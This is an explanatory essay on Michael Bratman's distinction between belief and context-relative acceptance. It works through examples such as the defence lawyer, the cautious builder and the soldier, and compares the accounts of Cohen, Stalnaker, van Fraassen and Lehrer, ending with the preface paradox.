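# Belief and acceptance: Bratman's distinction and the tests that separate the two states

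## Belief, credence and taking something for granted

Belief and acceptance are two attitudes a person can have towards a claim. To believe a claim is to take it to be true. To accept it, in the sense the philosopher Michael Bratman gave the word in the early 1990s, is to take it for granted when deciding what to do in a particular setting. People sometimes accept claims they think are false.

The usual example is a defence lawyer who thinks, on the evidence in the file, that her client embezzled the money. In court and while preparing for it, she treats his innocence as a premise of her defence. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, adds that she need not accept his innocence at brunch with her friends.

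The lawyer does not believe that her client is innocent. Belief normally shows itself in several ways at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions readiness to assent to the claim when one has no reason to hide one's opinion, surprise on learning that it is false, and reliance on its truth in carrying out one's plans. The lawyer relies on her client's innocence, but only at work. A confession would not surprise her, and she would not let him keep her own firm's books. She also learned nothing between the courtroom and the brunch table that could explain a change of mind.

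The lawyer is not merely pretending that her client is innocent, either. People pretend for an audience or for fun, and they can usually stop without losing anything. The lawyer relies on her client's innocence even when she is alone at her desk, choosing witnesses and paying an investigator to find out who else could have moved the money, and she has to live with the results of these decisions. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, denies that acceptance is mere pretence or mere supposition. To suppose something is to treat it as true to see what follows, without acting on it. The lawyer might suppose for an afternoon that the jury will trust the prosecution's accountant, see how much of her case is left, and then drop the idea.

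The philosophers' lawyer is a simplified figure, but working lawyers describe something close to it. The Transparency Project, a British group that explains the courts to the public, calls it a misunderstanding to think that a lawyer's job includes believing her client: "Lawyers don't do belief or disbelief." The writer then partly retracts this, allowing that lawyers may have such opinions but suppress them because opinions can distort their thinking. This is one practitioner's account, and it applies equally well to a lawyer who leaves the question of guilt open at work and to one who reasons from the assumption that her client is innocent.

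### Propositions, belief and credence

The lawyer accepts and disbelieves the same proposition, that her client is innocent. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. A propositional attitude is a state of mind directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P a sentence expressing the proposition. The client's mother hopes that he is innocent, the prosecutor doubts it, and a business partner with something to hide may fear it, so P is the same in each case although the attitudes differ.

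In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers use "outright belief" for a state that a person either has or lacks, with no degrees. Most outright beliefs are mundane and rarely thought about, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk or that the office is on the third floor. Soter, following Bratman, calls them the default background of deliberation and planning. People rely on them without checking each one, and wouldn't have time to check them all. On this account, beliefs also form more or less automatically as evidence comes in, and they change when the evidence does.

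A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0 means certainty that the proposition is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means that the person thinks it as likely to be true as false. One common way to measure a credence is with bets. Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. She should pay at most $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed, so her credence that it is open is 0.75.

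A lottery example casts doubt on the view that outright belief is just high credence. Some people find it natural to say that a sensible person with one ticket in a large fair lottery does not believe outright that she will lose. She regards the matter as open until the draw, although her credence in losing may be 0.9999. The same person believes outright that her son is at school, though her credence in that is well below 0.9999. If both descriptions are right, she has a higher credence in something she does not believe than in something she does. Not everyone shares the intuition about the ticket, and the relation between outright belief and credence remains in dispute, so it is safer to treat them as distinct.

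Acceptance differs from both belief and credence. The lawyer may accept that her client is innocent with a credence of 0.1, and Soter holds that accepting a proposition implies no particular level of confidence in it. In *On Theoretical and Practical Doxastic Attitudes*, Gauderis (2014) brings out the difference with two questions, which are how likely a person thinks a proposition is to be true and in what circumstances she would let her reasoning and actions depend on it. The lawyer has a clear answer to each, but nobody could work out the second answer from the first without knowing her job.

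### How belief and desire guide action

Most philosophers start from the view that people act on their desires in light of their beliefs. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of a man who raises his arm because he wants to signal for a cab and believes that he can do so by raising his arm. If he lacked either the desire or the belief, the action would no longer make sense. Similarly, someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella only if he would rather stay dry.

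Philosophers say that belief and desire differ in "direction of fit". A belief should match the world, and if it does not, the belief should change. A desire that does not match the world is merely unfulfilled, and the person who has it will try, if anything, to change the world.

Decision theory gives the picture a numerical form, with credences in place of outright beliefs and numbers in place of desires. The expected value of an action A is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that A would lead to it:

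EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the credence that A would lead to the first outcome and v₁ is how good that outcome would be for her, and so on for all n outcomes. According to the theory, she should choose the action with the highest total. The woman's credence that the restaurant is open is 0.75. Suppose walking there is worth 10 to her if it is open and −6 if it is closed, while staying at home is worth 2 either way. The expected value of walking is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−6) = 6, so she should go. Now suppose there is a storm, which changes only the value of a wasted walk, to −30. The expected value of walking is then 7.5 − 7.5 = 0, so she should stay at home. Her credence is 0.75 in both cases, so a person can stop relying on a claim because a mistake would be worse, without becoming less sure of the claim.

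On the belief-desire picture, anyone who takes a proposition for granted in reasoning about what to do must believe it. Muñoz (2017) calls this requirement familiar, though only alleged. The lawyer appears to break it regularly in her work, and few people would call her irrational for doing so.

A defender of the picture can reply that the lawyer believes her duty is to argue for her client and wants to do her duty, and that this belief and desire explain what she does in court. Paglieri answers Bratman's own examples this way in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, by pointing to further beliefs and goals. The reply explains well enough why she takes the case and pleads it, but it is less clear that it describes how she thinks while preparing it, when she asks who else had access to the accounts and reasons from there as though the culprit were still to be found.

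Bratman's doubts about the belief-desire picture began with the question of how people with little time manage to decide anything. His 1992 paper, reprinted in Bratman (1999), opens by stating the picture and adding "Or so we are taught to say." He then places his problem within the theory of planning from his 1987 book.

### Plans and their fixed background

Deliberation takes time, and the world can change in the meantime so that the assumptions it started from no longer hold. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Bratman's theory is that they cope by settling some matters in advance and leaving the details for later. His example in the paper on stability is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it doesn't include a way of getting from the hotel to the airport, which he has to work out before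 then. It also has to be consistent with his other plans and his beliefs, which rules out some options. The afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't consider it further. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit. He weighs desires and beliefs in the ordinary way only when choosing between these remaining options, comparing speed and convenience with cost.

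Deciding early saves no effort if one reopens every decision whenever a small piece of news comes in, so plans have to be fairly stable. Plans can still change, and someone who learns that they cannot carry out a plan must reconsider it, but the default is to leave plans alone. Bratman kept to this outline for decades. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he still describes partial plans as posing problems about means, filtering the solutions and framing practical thought.

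*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) considers someone who has decided to attend a meeting. She works out how to get there in time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and can usually base further reasoning on the assumption that she will be there. This last effect of plans matters most for acceptance, but the paper treats it as an influence on beliefs and concentrates on the other two.

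But any deliberation rests on many assumptions of this kind. The traveller choosing between cab and bus takes it for granted that the flight will leave, that the roads are open and that he will be well enough to go. He could give each of these a credence and calculate the expected value of each option, but that might take so long that he misses the plane. In practice he holds them fixed and thinks about the fare. Bratman's account of acceptance explains what one may hold fixed in this way when deliberating.

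Bratman holds that a person may reasonably include in the background something she does not believe and leave out something she does. The lawyer does both when she includes her client's innocence among her premises without believing it and excludes his guilt although she believes it. Bracketing is keeping a believed proposition out of the premises of a particular deliberation.

On this view, what belongs in the background depends on the practical context, meaning the situation in which someone deliberates, including their aims, their role, the pressures on them and the consequences of error. This context can change within a working day, even if the person stays in the same place. If the prosecutor offers a plea bargain at noon, the lawyer would serve her client badly by advising him on the premise that he is innocent. She should rely on what she really thinks of the evidence and its likely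 effect on a jury. When she returns to her list of witnesses at two o'clock, she can take his innocence for granted again.

### What the word "acceptance" covers

In ordinary English, "accept" has other uses. A defendant who accepts a plea bargain, for example, agrees to an offer. An offer is neither true nor false, and agreeing to it binds him whatever he thinks about the facts.

A convicted man may come to accept that he will spend two years in prison, in the sense of resigning himself to it. He already believed it when he was sentenced, and later he stops fighting it. Acceptance in Bratman's sense requires neither the belief nor the peace of mind.

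When a reporter writes that a witness under cross-examination accepted that the corridor was dark, the reporter means that she assented to the statement when counsel put it to her. Assent of this sort is something a person says at a particular moment. A lawyer can take her client's innocence for granted for months without telling anyone that he is innocent, and the witness can agree that the corridor was dark without ever making a decision that depends on it.

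Philosophers also use "acceptance" in technical senses. Paglieri finds separate notions of it in the philosophy of science, action, mind and language. The notion closest to Bratman's is L. Jonathan Cohen's, which treats acceptance as a policy of using a proposition as a premise, but even this differs from Bratman's in some respects.

Belief and acceptance may produce the same behavior for long stretches, so philosophers use three features to tell them apart. The test for context invariance, which Bratman calls "context independence", is whether the attitude stays the same across practical contexts when the evidence does not change. The test for stakes sensitivity is whether the attitude changes when the consequences of being wrong become more or less serious but the evidence stays the same. The test for evidence responsiveness is whether the attitude changes in response to new information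 bearing on whether the proposition is true.

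## Bratman's account of acceptance

Bratman argues in his 1992 paper that people do not always believe the things they hold fixed when they reason. A traveller with a plane to catch holds it fixed that the flight will leave and that the roads are open, and then thinks about the fare. The traveller probably believes both of these things, but in other cases, Bratman argues, people reason from things they only accept for the occasion.

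Bratman starts from his planning theory, in which partial plans create problems for the planner to solve and narrow down the solutions. At every stage, she needs assumptions about the world to tell which options would work and what she would have to give up for them.

Bratman presented the idea to researchers in artificial intelligence as well as to philosophers. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2014) lists a talk, "Context-Relative Acceptance", at the University of Maryland in November 1988 and at Cornell a month later. In March 1989 he gave it as an invited paper at an American Association of Artificial Intelligence symposium on limited rationality, which is the reasoning of agents, human or artificial, that cannot work everything out before they have to act.

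### Four marks of belief

Bratman distinguishes acceptance from belief by identifying four features of reasonable belief, any of which acceptance can lack.

Bratman writes that reasonable belief "is shaped primarily by evidence for what is believed" and by concern for its truth (quoted in Mosterín 2002, *Acceptance Without Belief*). Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, imagines believing that his house is haunted because he has heard ghostly noises and seen apparitions. If he finds out that a neighbour has been coming in at night wearing a white sheet, he may well give up the belief. An offer of money to keep believing in the ghosts would not be evidence for or against them. But practical considerations like money can give someone a reason to accept a proposition.

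Belief is also not normally under direct voluntary control. Mosterín can decide to raise his arm if someone offers him a thousand dollars to do it, but he can no more decide what to believe than what to see. He can read books in the hope that they will persuade him, though he can't control whether they do. Acceptance, however, can be as direct as raising an arm. The lawyer can decide to prepare her case on the premise that her client is innocent, and start at once.

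Beliefs should also fit together. Sanders cites Bratman's remark that a person can "agglomerate" her beliefs "into a larger, overall view". If she believes that the last train leaves at eleven and that the station is half an hour's walk away, she should be ready to combine the two and set out by half past ten. If her beliefs conflict, she has to give something up. Things accepted in different contexts don't have to fit together in this way. Mosterín describes an engineer who assumes unrealistically heavy traffic when deciding how strong to make a toll bridge, and a financial manager who assumes unrealistically light traffic when deciding whether the tolls will cover the cost. One person could do both jobs without reconciling these contradictory assumptions, because she would never use both in the same calculation.

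According to Paglieri, the main difference Bratman sees between belief and acceptance is the remaining mark, context independence. A reasonable person does not believe something relative to one situation but not another. Sanders's belief that his house has a roof does not depend on the time of day. If he stopped believing it, he would have changed his mind, and his friends would expect him to have learned something new. The lawyer, however, can stop taking her client's innocence for granted when the plea offer arrives at noon without changing her mind about whether he did it.

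These are marks of reasonable belief, and Bratman qualifies them with words like "normally" and "primarily". He can allow that people sometimes believe what suits them, or keep two conflicting beliefs apart for years, but he would call such beliefs unreasonable. These limits protect the marks from many counterexamples, but also make them less useful for recognising a belief that someone holds unreasonably.

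### The default background and how people adjust it

Beliefs are the default background of any deliberation. A woman packing for a weekend in Edinburgh puts in a coat because she believes it is cold there, without first deciding to use this belief as a premise.

Sometimes a person needs to assume more than she believes to make a decision. In Mosterín's example, he is offered life insurance under which he would pay a monthly fee until he is 70 and then receive a monthly payment until he dies. To judge whether this is a good deal, he needs a figure for how long he will live, but he has no definite belief about that. So he posits that he will live to 80, without believing that he will die then, and does the sums as if he will receive ten years of payments.

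At other times a person has a relevant belief but needs to leave it out of her reasoning. Suppose a juror hears about a confession that the judge then rules inadmissible. She may still believe that the defendant did it, since the ruling may give her no reason to think the confession false. But she should bracket the confession, reasoning towards her verdict as though she had never heard of it. Mosterín says that in such cases the belief remains in the background, although the person does not take it into account.

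These adjustments are small. The juror still relies on her beliefs about what the other witnesses said, how locks work and how long it takes to drive across town. *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* (Soter, 2025) describes accepting as blocking the usual effects of one belief, or perhaps a set of beliefs, while the rest guide the person as before. Soter compares it to suppressing anger, when a person still feels angry but keeps it out of her face and voice. On this account, accepting takes effort for as long as the belief lasts. That seems right for the juror, but it fits the insurance calculation less well because Mosterín has no belief about the date of his death to hold back.

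Bratman's account allows a person to accept what she also believes. The traveller, for example, believes that his flight will leave and also takes it for granted. Soter reads Bratman more narrowly, as holding that acceptance involves departing from one's belief. She adopts this usage because a belief that guides someone in the ordinary way needs no further explanation. For most beliefs, the choice between the two usages matters little. It matters more for a lawyer who is convinced that her client is innocent, but who would keep building the defence on his innocence even if she read his bank records tomorrow and lost that conviction. She has this readiness today, while she still believes he is innocent, but her belief does not explain it.

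### Simpler reasoning and the cost of error

Bratman holds that several kinds of practical pressure can make it reasonable to use a premise one does not believe. Paglieri lists five: the need to simplify one's reasoning, unequal costs of error, social cooperation, special relations to other people, and the preconditions of practical reasoning itself.

Cases of simplification are the weakest support for the distinction between belief and acceptance. Suppose a gardener laying out vegetable beds treats the ground as level, although she knows that it drops a few centimetres from one end to the other. When she lays a drain the next day, she takes the slope into account. While laying out the beds, she seems to accept that the ground is level without believing it. But on both days she also believes that the ground is close enough to level for growing vegetables. That belief explains why she ignores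 the slope when laying out the beds, so the explanation does not require acceptance. Paglieri reports that Bratman himself admits that cases of simplification are not conclusive.

Bratman has a better example, in which one kind of error would be worse than the other. He imagines planning a major construction project that will begin next month. He has to decide now whether to do the whole project at once or in two parts, and he is unsure whether he has enough money to do it all at once. The carpenter, the plumber and the other subcontractors can each give him only a range of possible costs. To be cautious, he takes it for granted that each will cost as much as the top of the range, and works out on that basis whether he can afford the whole project. He would reason differently if someone offered him a bet on the actual total, with the closer guess winning.

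Bratman gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. The builder has 55,000 to spend.

| | Bottom of range | Middle | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Plumber | 10,000 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| Electrician | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 38,000 | 48,000 | 58,000 |

With every cost at the top of its range, the builder is 3,000 short, so he splits the project. When a friend proposes the bet that evening, he says about 48,000, the sum of the middle figures. He has had no new estimates since the afternoon. A total of 48,000 would leave him 7,000 to spare, so he thinks he can probably afford to do everything at once, even though he has just planned his year on the assumption that he can't.

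The top figures suit the decision because one of the mistakes he could make is much worse than the other. If he splits the project unnecessarily, he loses some time and perhaps pays the carpenter to come twice. If he starts everything and the money runs out, he may spend the winter in a house without wiring. In the bet, a guess that is 5,000 too high is no worse than one that is 5,000 too low, so using the top figures would only make him more likely to lose. Bratman relies on a similar contrast in his example of a chair and a ladder, which are equally likely to hold, though a fall from the ladder would be worse.

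By taking the top of each range, the builder also avoids a difficult calculation. Suppose every figure within each range is equally likely. If the three bills vary independently, the chance that they come to more than 55,000 is a little under 2 per cent. If they rise and fall together, perhaps because all three trades are short of workers in the same month, the chance is 15 per cent. He has no easy way of finding out which is closer to the truth.

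### Cooperation and friendship

People who plan together need common premises, even when they disagree about the facts. Suppose two sisters are organising an anniversary party for their parents. One expects sixty guests and the other expects forty. If each relied on her own opinion, one would hire sixty chairs and the other would order food for forty. They settle on fifty and both plan for that. Neither believes that fifty people will come, and either can give her real estimate if a cousin asks her privately. But each has a reason to keep to the agreed number while planning, because the other is using it.

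Close relationships can also influence what a person accepts. Bratman imagines that a close friend has been accused of a terrible crime. The evidence of guilt is strong, but the friend insists he is innocent. Bratman suggests that friendship may be a reason to assume the friend's innocence in ordinary practical reasoning. If Bratman were planning a dinner party, for example, loyalty might make it reasonable to assume the friend is innocent and not treat the accusation as a reason to leave him off the list. But if Bratman were on the jury, he might well think that he should not assume innocence out of friendship.

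The example requires the same person to face both decisions with the same evidence, although real courts try to keep a defendant's friends off the jury. A juror must also start from a presumption of innocence, but the law requires this for strangers and friends alike, and the juror must drop the presumption if the prosecution proves its case. The host makes his assumption out of loyalty, and he can keep it throughout the dinner even though he cannot rebut the evidence.

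Some philosophers, known as epistemic partialists, think that loyalty requires more than this. They hold that a good friend sometimes owes it to the other person to believe she is innocent despite the evidence. Soter discusses a student, Mateo, whose best friend Shelby may have cheated in a statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw Shelby looking at her inner arm, which now has a smudge of ink on it. Shelby has cheated and lied about it before, and this time she did much better than usual. Soter thinks that if friendship requires any particular state of mind from Mateo here, it requires acceptance. He can accept that nobody has shown Shelby to be guilty while still thinking that she probably cheated.

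In Soter's version, acceptance extends beyond the guest list to how Mateo treats Shelby more generally and how he thinks about her. He should speak well of her to others, give her an important role in the next group project, and avoid brooding over why she did it or dwelling on the last time she cheated. Soter wants to answer the complaint that a friend who acts supportively while privately going over the evidence is insincere. On her proposal, Mateo is doing more than acting, since he is also trying to change his own thoughts. But this may not satisfy Shelby if she wants him to believe that she is honest.

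### The soldier's plans

Bratman's last kind of pressure comes from planning itself. Palma (2000), in *Faces of Intention*, a review of the book that reprints Bratman's paper, remarks that someone who intends to go to Rome tomorrow assumes that he will be alive tomorrow. Most travellers believe this without thinking about it. In Bratman's example, a soldier in a war zone writes in a morning letter that he doubts he will survive the day. He then plans his daily tour of the battlefield, taking it for granted that he will be there to carry it out. Because he needs some such assumption to start planning, it may be reasonable for him to accept it despite his doubts.

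The builder could have tried to work with probabilities instead of making his cautious assumption. Bratman's question implies that the soldier has no alternative, which seems too strong, because the soldier could make every step of his plan conditional. For example, he could plan to inspect the eastern trench if he is alive at noon, and to visit the field hospital if he is still alive at two. This plan would send him to the same places at the same times as an unconditional one, and if he died, the lack of further instructions would make no difference.

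But the condition would not change most of his planning. Whatever his chances of survival, he will need a route to the hospital only if he is alive, so he may as well drop the "if" when choosing one. He has to bring the doubt back when his death would affect somebody else. If he is the only one who knows where the mines are, he should tell his deputy before he sets out, and he cannot assume he will return when deciding whether to do so. Nor can he assume it when writing the letter, because its readers may have to live without him.

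### Supposing and pretending

Each of these people reasons from a proposition that he or she doubts or does not believe. Bratman denies that they are only supposing it or only pretending, and his reason is easier to see from several cases than from the lawyer's alone.

The builder can suppose that the total will be 58,000 and find that he would be 3,000 short, then suppose that it will be 48,000 and find that he would have 7,000 left. He learns only what would follow if each figure were correct, and he can do both within five minutes and still have no idea what to do about the project. He accepts the higher figure only when he stops treating it as hypothetical, bases his decision on it and tells the electrician not to come until next year.

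The terminology can mislead because many philosophers define supposition in terms of acceptance. *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* describes a standard view on which supposing something involves, among other things, accepting it temporarily. This view owes much to a footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey about two people arguing over what will happen if some proposition is true. Ramsey wrote that if they both doubt the proposition, they add it hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue on that basis. Acceptance in this sense may end when the argument does, and neither person need do anything as a result. Bratman uses the word only when the proposition helps determine what the person actually does.

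Bratman's examples of acceptance do not seem to be cases of pretence, which Mosterín describes as behaving like an actor on a stage, hiding one's real dispositions in order to deceive others about what one believes or accepts. A host who thinks his guest is guilty and chats to him about the garden might just be pretending, but Bratman's host already takes his friend's innocence for granted when he is alone, deciding whom to invite, with no one to deceive. The soldier is even less likely to be pretending, since he has put his doubts in writing. The builder would happily tell anyone who asked that he expects to pay less than he has planned for.

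### What makes an acceptance reasonable

Bratman holds that a practical pressure makes an acceptance reasonable only when the pressure bears on the decision at hand, so people may not accept whatever they like. Loyalty bears on the dinner invitation but has no proper place in a verdict, because the court has asked the juror whether the prosecution has proved its case.

A strong wish is not enough either. Suppose the builder wants to finish before the summer and therefore takes it for granted that every cost will be at the bottom of its range. The total is then 38,000, and he hires everyone at once. His wish is a practical consideration and it influences him, but he was doing the sums to avoid running out of money. Taking the top figures serves that purpose, while taking the bottom figures is least likely to show that he might run out.

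The rule of taking the top of the range can still be too cautious. Suppose that splitting the project would add 1,000 to the cost. If there is a 15 per cent chance that the money runs out, splitting is better if running out would cost the builder more than about 6,700, since 15 per cent of that is 1,000. If the chance is just under 2 per cent, the threshold rises to about 53,000. A builder who could borrow the missing 3,000 from his brother should probably go ahead with the whole project. The rule is reasonable for someone who cannot easily find out the odds and has a lot to lose. Paglieri, who thinks that beliefs and goals explain the case without acceptance, would limit the rule to much the same circumstances.

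Evidence still affects what the builder may reasonably accept. He got the top figures from the subcontractors. If the plumber rings to say that the pipes are worse than he thought and the work could cost 18,000, the builder should plan for 60,000. If the electrician offers a fixed price of 8,000, the builder should plan for 54,000, which is less than he has, so he can do the whole project at once after all.

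## Other accounts of acceptance and how they differ

Bratman's builder relies on the top figures when planning his year but drops them when a friend proposes a bet. Other philosophers, however, use "acceptance" for attitudes that may last a lifetime, or that include belief as a special case. They disagree about whether anyone who believes a claim also accepts it, whether a person can accept a claim in every context, and whether someone who accepts several claims must accept what follows from them.

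### Cohen's feeling and policy

L. Jonathan Cohen set out his account in a 1989 paper and the book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). On his definition, a person who believes a proposition is normally disposed "to feel it true" when she thinks about the matter. She accepts the proposition if she has a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not she feels it to be true.

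Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, point out that Cohen classifies belief as a disposition to feel something, not a disposition to act. Suppose a man believes that he locked the back door. If his wife asks, he feels that he did, but he may still go down to check, since Cohen's definition doesn't specify how he acts on the feeling. He doesn't have the feeling all evening, and Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, lists Cohen's reasons why it may be absent even when the subject comes up: the man may have trouble remembering, need to concentrate on something else, or have other beliefs that crowd it out.

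Cohen's distinction makes most sense where people have to answer for their reasoning. He asks whether jurors should declare in their verdict what they involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who has obeyed a ruling to disregard a confession may still feel, because of the confession, that the defendant is guilty. If jurors had to vote according to their feelings, she might have to vote guilty. Cohen raises the same question about scientific knowledge, which he thinks might consist in a policy rather than a feeling.

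Cohen's account of belief is weaker than his account of acceptance. Gilbert and Pilchman report Raimo Tuomela's objection that the feeling Cohen describes amounts to little more than the thought that the proposition is true. Leslie Stevenson objects that someone may feel that her husband is in the house although she knows he is dead, and this does not look like a belief that he is there. Alston keeps the feeling but adds other tendencies, such as saying yes when asked, being surprised to learn otherwise, and using the proposition as a premise. These objections do not affect Cohen's account of acceptance, because a person can have a policy of using a premise whatever belief turns out to be.

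### Stalnaker's family of attitudes

Robert Stalnaker introduced acceptance in 1984 as a general term, with belief as one kind of acceptance. According to his definition, which Paglieri quotes, to accept a proposition is to treat it as true "in one way or another" and to ignore, at least for the moment, the possibility that it is false. Presuming, postulating, assuming and supposing all count as acceptance in this sense, and Bratman's acceptance would too.

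Stalnaker's broad term is useful because people with different attitudes can reason together. When two engineers discuss whether a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry, one may believe the girders are sound while the other assumes it for the sake of argument. They can follow each other's calculations and catch each other's mistakes because both have set aside the possibility of a cracked girder.

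*A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* cites a later definition of Stalnaker's, on which accepting a proposition means treating it as true "for some reason". On this definition, the common ground of a conversation contains only propositions that everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation. At a funeral, for example, a cousin may mention the dead man's generosity, and the other mourners may talk for an hour as if he had been generous, although half of them thought he was stingy. Someone who knew only the mourners' beliefs would find the conversation hard to follow.

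Stalnaker's notion of acceptance is so broad that someone who accepts a proposition may be staking her savings on it or merely trying out an argument. Bratman needs a narrower notion because he wants to explain what people do.

### Accepting a scientific theory

Bas van Fraassen's account in *The Scientific Image* (1980) concerns scientific theories. He holds that a scientist can accept a theory without believing that it is true. She need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody ever observes. A chemist who accepts atomic theory in this sense believes that it is right about the weight of every sample and the colour of every flame, but she may have no opinion on whether atoms exist.

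Theories are never complete, so someone who accepts one also joins a research programme and commits to dealing with new phenomena using the theory's concepts. Van Fraassen says this commitment is neither true nor false, though later work may vindicate it.

Two theories could agree about everything observable and differ only about what can't be observed, in which case no observation would favour either. A chemist who believes only her theory's claims about observable things gives up no predictions and runs less risk of being wrong.

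Paglieri replies that this acceptance combines a belief and a commitment, so "acceptance" is only a convenient name for the pair. He also doubts that the idea works outside science. If someone accepts that Barack Obama is a smart man, the claim has no unobservable part for her to withhold belief from, and she would ordinarily just believe it.

Lehrer (2000), in *Acceptance and Belief Revisited*, treats belief as a first-order state and acceptance as a higher-level state that ordinarily rests on a favourable evaluation of a belief. A gambler may find himself believing that red is due after six blacks, but on reflection refuse to accept it. Lehrer connects belief with information and acceptance with knowledge, so acceptance in his sense concerns whether a belief is fit to count as knowledge more than it concerns getting through a practical task.

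### Does belief imply acceptance?

Stalnaker treats belief as a kind of acceptance, so on his account believing something entails accepting it. Paglieri lists Pascal Engel and K. Brad Wray as agreeing that belief entails acceptance, and Cohen, Bratman and Tuomela as disagreeing.

Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, uses an example to argue against Stalnaker. Jana, a detective, is convinced that Tex, a politician she hates, killed a man. She knows that her politics should not influence the investigation and that she could lose her job if they did. So she uses neither Tex's guilt nor his innocence as a premise in deciding which leads to follow. Flamini calls this suspending acceptance, and Jana does it while still believing that Tex is guilty.

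Stalnaker could answer that Jana does treat Tex's guilt as true "in one way or another", for instance when she decides not to vote for him. On his definition she then accepts that Tex is guilty, even though she doesn't use this at work. Bratman could agree with all of this, because so far he is answering a different question, about what she takes for granted in the investigation.

Cohen and Stalnaker would disagree about whether a belief could guide nothing. Cohen can allow such a belief, because a person might feel that a proposition is true and never use it as a premise. Stalnaker explains belief partly by how it disposes people to act, so for him a state that could never guide anyone would hardly be a belief.

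As Alston reads him, Cohen holds that only what is accepted can serve as a premise, so people who reason from their beliefs must also accept them. The woman packing for Edinburgh would need a policy in addition to her belief about the cold. Bratman's view that beliefs serve as premises by default seems closer to how people reason when they pack. Alston sees no point in accepting what one firmly believes, though he allows that deliberately accepting something might strengthen a weak belief in it.

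On van Fraassen's account, accepting a theory involves both believing that it is right about observable things and being committed to working with it. Anyone who believes that a theory is true should also believe that it is right about observable things, but may lack the commitment. A retired chemist, for example, may believe that atomic theory is true and have no intention of working with it again.

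### Acceptance in every context

In his 1989 paper, Cohen allowed that a person may use an accepted proposition as a premise "in some or all contexts". The book's definition mentions only "a particular context", but a policy can still cover any number of contexts. Bratman emphasises acceptances that people drop when the situation changes, whereas Cohen's wording allows for ones they never drop.

Alston imagines a philosopher who has weighed the arguments about free will and thinks they favour the libertarian position, on which people sometimes choose freely in a way that earlier causes do not settle. She announces this as her view, defends it against objections and draws conclusions from it. But the opposing arguments impress her too much for her to feel as sure of it as she is that she is sitting at a computer. Suppose that she also relies on free will when she decides whether to forgive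 her brother and when she votes on prison sentences. She then uses the premise wherever it is relevant, but on Cohen's definition she still does not believe it.

Context invariance alone cannot prove belief. The philosopher has no reason to suspend her policy when she moves from the seminar room to the family dinner, so an observer who looked only for changes between contexts would take her attitude for a belief. The lawyer would fail the same test, because the lawyer's attitude would change outside work.

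The example depends on how much weight one gives the feeling. Alston himself says that accepting a proposition brings nearly all the tendencies that belief does, except the tendency to feel that it is so. Someone who shares Tuomela's doubts about such feelings might say that the philosopher simply believes in free will, with a middling credence, in which case the test gave the right answer.

A different case avoids this difficulty. Shooting instructors teach people to treat every gun as loaded. Suppose an instructor follows this rule in the shop, on the range and at home, even when she has just emptied the gun herself. She would be astonished if it went off, so she does not believe it is loaded, whatever one thinks about feelings. If offered a bet, she would bet that the gun was empty, and in that context she would not use the premise that it is loaded. But an observer could watch her handle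 guns for years without seeing her make such a bet. Nobody could settle such a bet about free will.

### Deduction and the preface paradox

Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, reports that Cohen takes all acceptance to be closed under deduction, meaning that accepting some claims involves accepting everything that follows logically from them taken together. Cohen also holds that nobody can accept claims that she knows to be inconsistent.

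Closure also follows naturally from Stalnaker's account, at least among things accepted for a single purpose. If accepting a claim means ignoring the possibilities in which it is false, then whatever follows from it is true in all the remaining possibilities. Bratman's acceptances need not combine across contexts, as in the toll bridge example. For van Fraassen, closure can fail even within science. Two theories may each fit everything observable but contradict each other about the unobservable. A scientist could then believe that each theory is empirically adequate, but she could not believe that their conjunction is, because it is a contradiction.

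Many philosophers have thought that beliefs should be consistent and closed under logical consequence, which Dellsén calls Deductive Cogency. Nobody can think of every consequence of their beliefs, so the demand covers what people would be prepared to believe if they noticed that it followed. Dellsén illustrates its appeal with the example of an author whose critic proves that several claims in her book together entail a controversial conclusion. She may embrace the conclusion or give up one of the claims, but it would be outrageous for her to stand by all of them and deny that they commit her to anything further.

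The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is a problem for this demand. In Dellsén's version, a historian has good reason to believe each claim in her book about European emigration to North America. But she knows that long books contain mistakes, and she says in the preface that hers must contain some too. If she believes both the preface and all the claims, her beliefs are inconsistent.

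Suppose the book makes 100 claims, her credence in each is 0.99, and the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.63. The chance that everything so far is true falls below one half at the sixty-ninth claim. Independence matters here. If all the claims came from one archive and would stand or fall together, the chance that the whole book is true could be as high as 0.99. Few books are like that.

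This calculation matters because many philosophers tie justified belief to high credence. Suppose a person may believe any claim to which she gives a credence above 0.9. The historian may then believe each of her claims but not their conjunction, although it follows from them. Dellsén points out that even two claims can produce this result, since two independent claims with credences of 0.94 both pass the threshold, while their conjunction, at about 0.88, does not.

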